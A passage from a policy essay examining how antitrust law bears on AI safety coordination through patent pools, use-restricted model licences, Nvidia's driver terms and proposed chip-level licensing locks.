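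A pool that licenses everyone who passes a neutral safety test resembles private standard-setting, which US courts usually judge by the rule of reason. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company claimed that a gas association had refused to approve its burner after unfair tests that its competitors influenced, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Court held that the companies could be liable, but accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers if they rest on expert judgement and the procedures prevent bias.

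The pool should therefore let outsiders write and run the test, publish the criteria, allow appeals and apply the test to its own members. It might also subsidise the audits, because a $2 million audit is trivial for the largest developers but could keep a start-up out of the market.

The pool could leave its members free to license their patents separately. A developer that failed the test would still need permission from each of Alder, Birch and Cedar, so one independent refusal would stop it. But the members couldn't agree in advance that one of them would refuse. If the test were so strict that nobody could pass, a court would probably treat the pool as a joint refusal to license.

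Felstead considers a similar arrangement, in which each laboratory signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement to pause, but still risky, because one laboratory's failed test can stop another's work. A pool that judged each model only on its own results would avoid that particular problem.

**A nonprofit that owns patents by itself.** This is the safest of the three designs, and its main risk comes from how the nonprofit acquires the patents. An ordinary purchase from one owner is unlikely to raise a competition law problem. But if Alder, Birch and Cedar all donated their patents on the understanding that the nonprofit would withhold them, Fir could argue that the donations amounted to a joint refusal to license. Fir could make a similar argument if Birch paid the nonprofit to sue Birch's competitors.

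### Does safety count as a defence?

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineering society that barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

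The US Supreme Court has held that Congress already decided in favour of competition, and that judges can't revisit that decision for a particular industry. In 2021 it also declined to give college sports special treatment on the basis of their social aims. These rulings are a serious obstacle for an AI pool, because the usual argument for slowing down together is that competition makes the companies careless.

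Safety can still matter under the rule of reason if it makes a product better for its buyers. A pool's members could argue that hospitals will buy more AI if they trust the pool's certificate. But the main reason for the pool is to benefit people who never buy the product, for example by protecting them from a pandemic. The members would find it harder to use those benefits to justify higher prices or fewer choices for customers.

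A court might be more lenient with AI because, as Felstead notes, the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in litigation testing this. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, objects to weighing safety against competition, arguing that agencies lack the expertise and that accepting safety as a justification could lead to accepting many other social and economic goals.

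### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments eventually reach a global agreement. Coordination between companies is the main antitrust problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says it could include shared checkpoints, where a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass alignment tests before its developer continues, and joint limits on the computing power used for training.

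Amodei recognised the problem and wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He worried that they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors, and stressed that this was his personal opinion. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust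 waiver.

Other officials thought that existing law was flexible enough. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The EU's competition chief also raised concerns about AI companies, and the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* summarises her view.

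Much of this disagreement comes from using "safety cooperation" to mean very different things. In 2014 the US agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Warnings about dangerous model behaviour are similar, but an agreement on how fast to develop models is not. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

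On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company is allowed to slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs' evidence seems thin, because it relies heavily on public statements of support for an essay. A patent pool would give plaintiffs a signed contract instead, but they would still have to show that they had lost something. In a separate case, a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better options (The Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026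 Update*). The government doesn't need to prove such a loss to get an injunction.

### Routes to permission

The easiest route is a business review letter from the Justice Department. Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance or letters. A letter would suit a pool with a neutral test, since the department has cleared ordinary pools this way. But a letter states only the department's current intentions, and the leadership of its Antitrust Division changed during 2026. States and private plaintiffs could still sue, although a court might find the letter persuasive.

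Congress could go further and pass an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to plaintiffs' actual losses if the companies have notified the government. But the Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the licensing of inventions made outside the joint venture, so it wouldn't help companies that pooled patents they already owned. A new exemption could cover such a pool, but it might also protect the members from competitors, as Ferguson feared. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring neutral tests and setting an expiry date.

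Informal encouragement from officials would not protect a pool from antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved of their plan to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The Defense Production Act offers more formal protection by giving companies that join a government-sponsored agreement a defence against antitrust claims. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used it so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The Act would be a much less obvious fit for an agreement to reduce the supply of a technology.

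Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In his essay, Amodei also called regulation the most effective way to slow development, because it covers companies that won't cooperate. Competitors may lawfully lobby for such a law together, even if it would benefit them. If Congress passed it, they would not need a patent pool to enforce compliance among themselves.

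## What have use restrictions in licences for AI models and chips achieved?

A company doesn't need an antitrust waiver to set conditions on its own technology. Since 2022, many AI developers have attached lists of forbidden uses to their published models, more than 100,000 in total, relying mostly on copyright and contract instead of patents. This is the only large trial of conditional licensing in AI so far.

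### What the licences require

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) grew out of a 2018 proposal. The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use, change and share a model for free, even commercially, as long as they avoid the uses the licence prohibits. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM on such terms in 2022, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did the same.

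McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of forbidden use. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medical advice or weapons. Stable Diffusion's licence does not ban military use.

Anyone who shares an OpenRAIL model or a modified version of it must impose the same use restrictions on recipients. Unlike the GPL, OpenRAIL licences also treat offering the model as an online service as sharing it.

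Revocation is the weakest part of these licences. The copyright grant in the Stable Diffusion licence is irrevocable, but the developer reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". The developer cannot remotely control a file on someone else's computer, so in practice it would have to go to court and argue that the licence never permitted the forbidden use.

Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, included an acceptable-use policy that banned military uses, among others. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, who then had to delete the model. The licence also protected Meta's business by requiring separate permission, which Meta could refuse, for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. Because the threshold applied only on the release date, it affected a few very large companies but not start-ups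 that grew later. Users also couldn't use Llama 2's output to improve other language models, a rule that Meta relaxed in 2024.

### How many models have them?

McDuff and colleagues found 209 models with RAIL licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2022. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24 percent of all models with a stated licence, second to Apache 2.0. Another 3,566 used the Llama 2 licence. Much of the growth came from people adapting a few popular models such as Stable Diffusion, whose licence terms they had to pass on. By downloads, RAIL ranked only fourth among licence types.

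The best later count, from April 2025, is in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). They found 114,797 models with licences written for machine learning, a category that includes both RAIL and Llama terms. That was 19 percent of the models with a stated licence, compared with about 26 percent for RAIL and Llama 2 together in January 2024. The categories differ a little, but the share of restricted models seems to have fallen even as their number more than doubled.

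Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Among models for software engineering, Apache 2.0 and MIT licences dominated in May 2026, according to an updated version of *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025). More than a third of the models and other components examined in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) had no declared licence.

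### Do the restrictions reach the next user?

Jewitt and colleagues also tested whether restrictions carry over when programmers build a model into an application. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that mentioned them. They analysed the code to check that each program actually loaded the model. This left 136,375 projects, whose licences they compared with those of the models.

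The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5 percent of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In about 85 percent of these conflicts, a project with permissive terms used a model with a machine-learning licence. Only 0.4 percent of the projects that used such a model kept a machine-learning licence.

These figures probably overstate how many people broke a licence. A typical application doesn't contain the model, only a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face. An MIT License on the application covers the programmer's own code and leaves the model's terms unchanged. The share of conflicts also depends heavily on which licences count as compatible. It was 1.1 percent with one existing compatibility table and 3.2 percent with another. Jewitt and colleagues prefer their own table because the older ones take little account of AI licences.

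Someone who installs an application built on an AI model may still never learn which uses the model's licence forbids. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. When a model had a machine-learning licence, the application kept that licence 4.2 percent of the time. Of the 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and stated a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence label. The study covers only models whose developers disclose their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face, and it tracks licence labels, not what users do.

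Developers are also careless with permissive licences, which do not restrict use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 percent of models labelled with a permissive licence omitted the full licence text, which those licences require them to include. This suggests that much of the loss of use restrictions comes from neglect, and that few people are deliberately removing safety rules.

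Developers also drop restrictions when they adapt one model into another, even though the duty to pass them on clearly applies in that case. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive along chains of adapted models.

### Has anyone enforced them?

No developer appears to have sued anyone for using a model in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction. They point to Stable Diffusion as an obvious test case because many people have used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made such images, but under California's unfair competition law.

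In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the military, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said that this broke its policy, but it had no practical way to withdraw the model. Within days it announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A licensor can therefore waive a restriction for users it favours and still be unable to enforce it against others.

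Takedowns are a little more common. In March 2023 Meta used a copyright notice to have GitHub remove a program for downloading leaked copies of the first LLaMA model. Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, citing the licence of the software behind it, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). The paper describes Hugging Face as using licences to justify politically motivated takedowns as well as safety-related ones. This should worry supporters of ethical licences, because a vague ban on misuse can also protect a powerful politician from satire.

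Removing a model from one site doesn't delete existing copies, and sites are poorly placed to judge how people use models. For example, Gorwa and Veale note that OpenRAIL terms against undeclared realistic images of people leave a site to decide what counts as realistic. In 2022 Hugging Face considered a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan, a forum known for hate speech. Staff could not find a licence or access rule that would limit the model to research, so they blocked it completely.

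### Does anyone own a model's weights?

Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers avoid court because they might lose. Copyright protects human expression, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically until the model predicts well. A court could therefore decide that the weights are purely functional and that nobody holds a copyright in them.

The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but could sue only people who agreed to the contract. Someone who gets the weights from a friend may not have agreed to it. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that restrict the copying of material the owner has no copyright in. Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it doesn't own, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022.

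Even if a model's copyright is valid, breaking a use restriction might not infringe it, because copyright covers acts such as copying and adapting a work, not every use of it. In the case about World of Warcraft bots, the court held that breaking a licence condition is infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A person who uses a lawfully downloaded model to harass someone may not be violating any of these rights.

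A patent is stronger in this respect, since its owner can forbid use even by people who never agreed to any terms. But most developers that publish models don't own patents on the essential methods, and publishing the weights might exhaust their rights under any patents they do own.

### Are unenforced restrictions worth having?

Contractor and colleagues defended the licences on the grounds that developers can use them immediately, while governments take years to write rules. They expected the licences to matter most for models that are expensive to recreate, since a user who rejects the terms can't easily build a substitute. That argument is weaker now that users can choose among many capable open models.

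McDuff and colleagues add that developers know the limits of their own models. A poor translation system might be fine for holiday reading but dangerous in a hospital, and a general law can't easily make that distinction. They also argue that without such licences, many researchers would have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. The four developers they interviewed, all of whom had used such licences, described much the same conflict between openness and concern about misuse, though developers who chose other licences might have disagreed.

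*Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, a blog post replying to Contractor and colleagues, objects that bad actors will ignore the terms and that nobody can monitor compliance. A developer that discovers a new danger after release can't add terms covering it to the licences people already have. The post argues that governments should instead treat powerful models like medicines or pesticides, with testing before wide release.

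Henderson and Lemley think many of the restrictions should be unenforceable, because they can discourage honest safety research and stop competitors from building rival models. They would leave it to legislators to separate good uses from bad ones. They admit that this would give developers even fewer tools against misuse.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the developers it covers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep this feature. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This gives developers a legal reason to enforce their terms that they otherwise lack. But the duty to revoke applies only if the developer finds out, and Henderson and Lemley warn legislators not to assume that such licence terms will hold up in court.

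The restrictions have probably most influenced companies with cautious lawyers. That has some value, because a hospital or a bank might drop a project that the licence forbids. It also means that the terms mainly burden the users who least need restricting.

### The return to permissive terms

Some leading developers have since dropped use restrictions. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released its new open model in August under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called this an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the advocacy group OpenUK, welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions. Meta wanted to win back developers who had moved to Chinese models.

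The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, in 2025. Version 1.1 came out on 28 May 2026, and Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would adopt it for future releases in four families of models. By August Nvidia had used it for 19 models, and at least seven other organisations had used one of the two versions, according to Dolan (2026) in *For Approval*. Nvidia still lists its Isaac GR00T robotics models under its own licence and Apache 2.0.

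OpenMDW covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets together. Users may do anything with the model and its output, as long as they keep the licence and notices when they share the model. They lose their rights only if they sue someone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to such a suit against them. As in SAIL, the owner withdraws permission over litigation, not dangerous conduct. Unlike OpenMDW, an earlier Nvidia licence ended the rights of anyone who removed a model's safety guardrails without adding similar ones, which came closer to a safety condition.

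The accepted definition of open-source software also discourages use restrictions, because it forbids discrimination against any field of activity. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, to approve OpenMDW 1.1. The argument that followed was about the licence's clause on lawsuits. *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026) quotes Dolan's reply that the definition has no rule on what may end a licence.

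*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that a growing share of downloads in 2025 came from models whose developers make users accept conditions or share information first. Such requirements make it easier to prove that a user agreed to the terms. But Gorwa and Veale point out that sites don't check the contact details people enter, so the person who agreed may be hard to find.

### Nvidia's ban on consumer cards in data centres

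Chipmakers have tried use restrictions too. In December 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for the driver software that lets computers use its GeForce and Titan graphics cards, barring the software's use in data centres except for blockchain processing. Nvidia's Titan V card cost $2,999, about a third as much as the comparable data-centre product, so customers had a strong reason to use the cheaper card.

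Nvidia could not have imposed this restriction through its patents, because under the Lexmark ruling it exhausted its patent rights in the cards by selling them. But a graphics card is of little use without its driver, and Nvidia licensed the driver instead of selling it. A company can therefore sometimes restrict how buyers use a product it has sold by controlling the software the product needs.

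It is hard to tell how much Nvidia's datacenter ban achieved. Nvidia did not define "datacenter", and said it didn't intend to stop research on a smaller scale than that. It does not appear to have sued a customer over the clause, and several smaller cloud companies openly rent out GeForce cards. The largest cloud companies buy data-centre chips, but they might have done so without the ban, because those chips have more memory and faster connections. As with the model licences, the clause probably worked best on companies with a reputation to protect and a continuing need for Nvidia's goodwill.

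### Chips that need a licence to run

A chipmaker could avoid the problem of detecting violations by building the restriction into the chip. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such mechanisms for AI chips, and James Petrie described how to do it by changing the chip's firmware, its built-in software. This is usually called offline licensing, because the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

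It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a public key, a number that lets the chip check digital signatures but not forge them.
2. An issuer, such as the manufacturer or a government, signs a licence that lets one particular chip do a fixed amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts its work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence.

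Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and its licence allows 7.8 × 10²¹ in total. The chip would use up this allowance in 90 days if it ran constantly, or in 180 days if it ran half the time. A smuggler could use a stolen chip until the allowance ran out but could not get a renewal, so enforcing the limit would not require finding the chip or taking its new owner to court.

The lock solves only part of the problem, because it cannot detect whether a model is dangerous. The issuer could require developers to pass a safety audit before each renewal, but someone would still have to carry out the audit. Refusing a renewal would also stop everything else the developer ran on those chips, including models that had passed. The issuer could respond faster by granting smaller allowances, but then a fault in its systems would shut down customers sooner. To match the 72-hour deadline in Alder's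 draft licence, it would have to renew every chip about every three days.

Owners also physically possess the chips and have time to attack them. Lexmark put microchips in its discounted cartridges to block refilling, and refill companies found ways around them. In 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast some GeForce cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it almost entirely. A lock on AI chips would need much better security, since a government might spend heavily to break it. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license every chip.

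The lock would also give its issuer a lot of power, and foreign customers might not trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including the possibility of remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had this feature and argued publicly against building "kill switches" into chips. If American chips had locks, customers who feared being cut off would have a reason to buy from other countries. Locks also might not cover existing chips, many of which would keep working for years and might not accept a secure update.

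Patents could still help, because an owner can limit what its licensees manufacture. Alder could license a chip patent only for chips that contain the lock, and a manufacturer that left out the lock would infringe before any sale exhausted the patent. The DVD industry similarly licensed its encryption technology only to manufacturers that built copy protection into their players. In 1999 programmers broke the encryption after finding a poorly hidden key in one licensed player.
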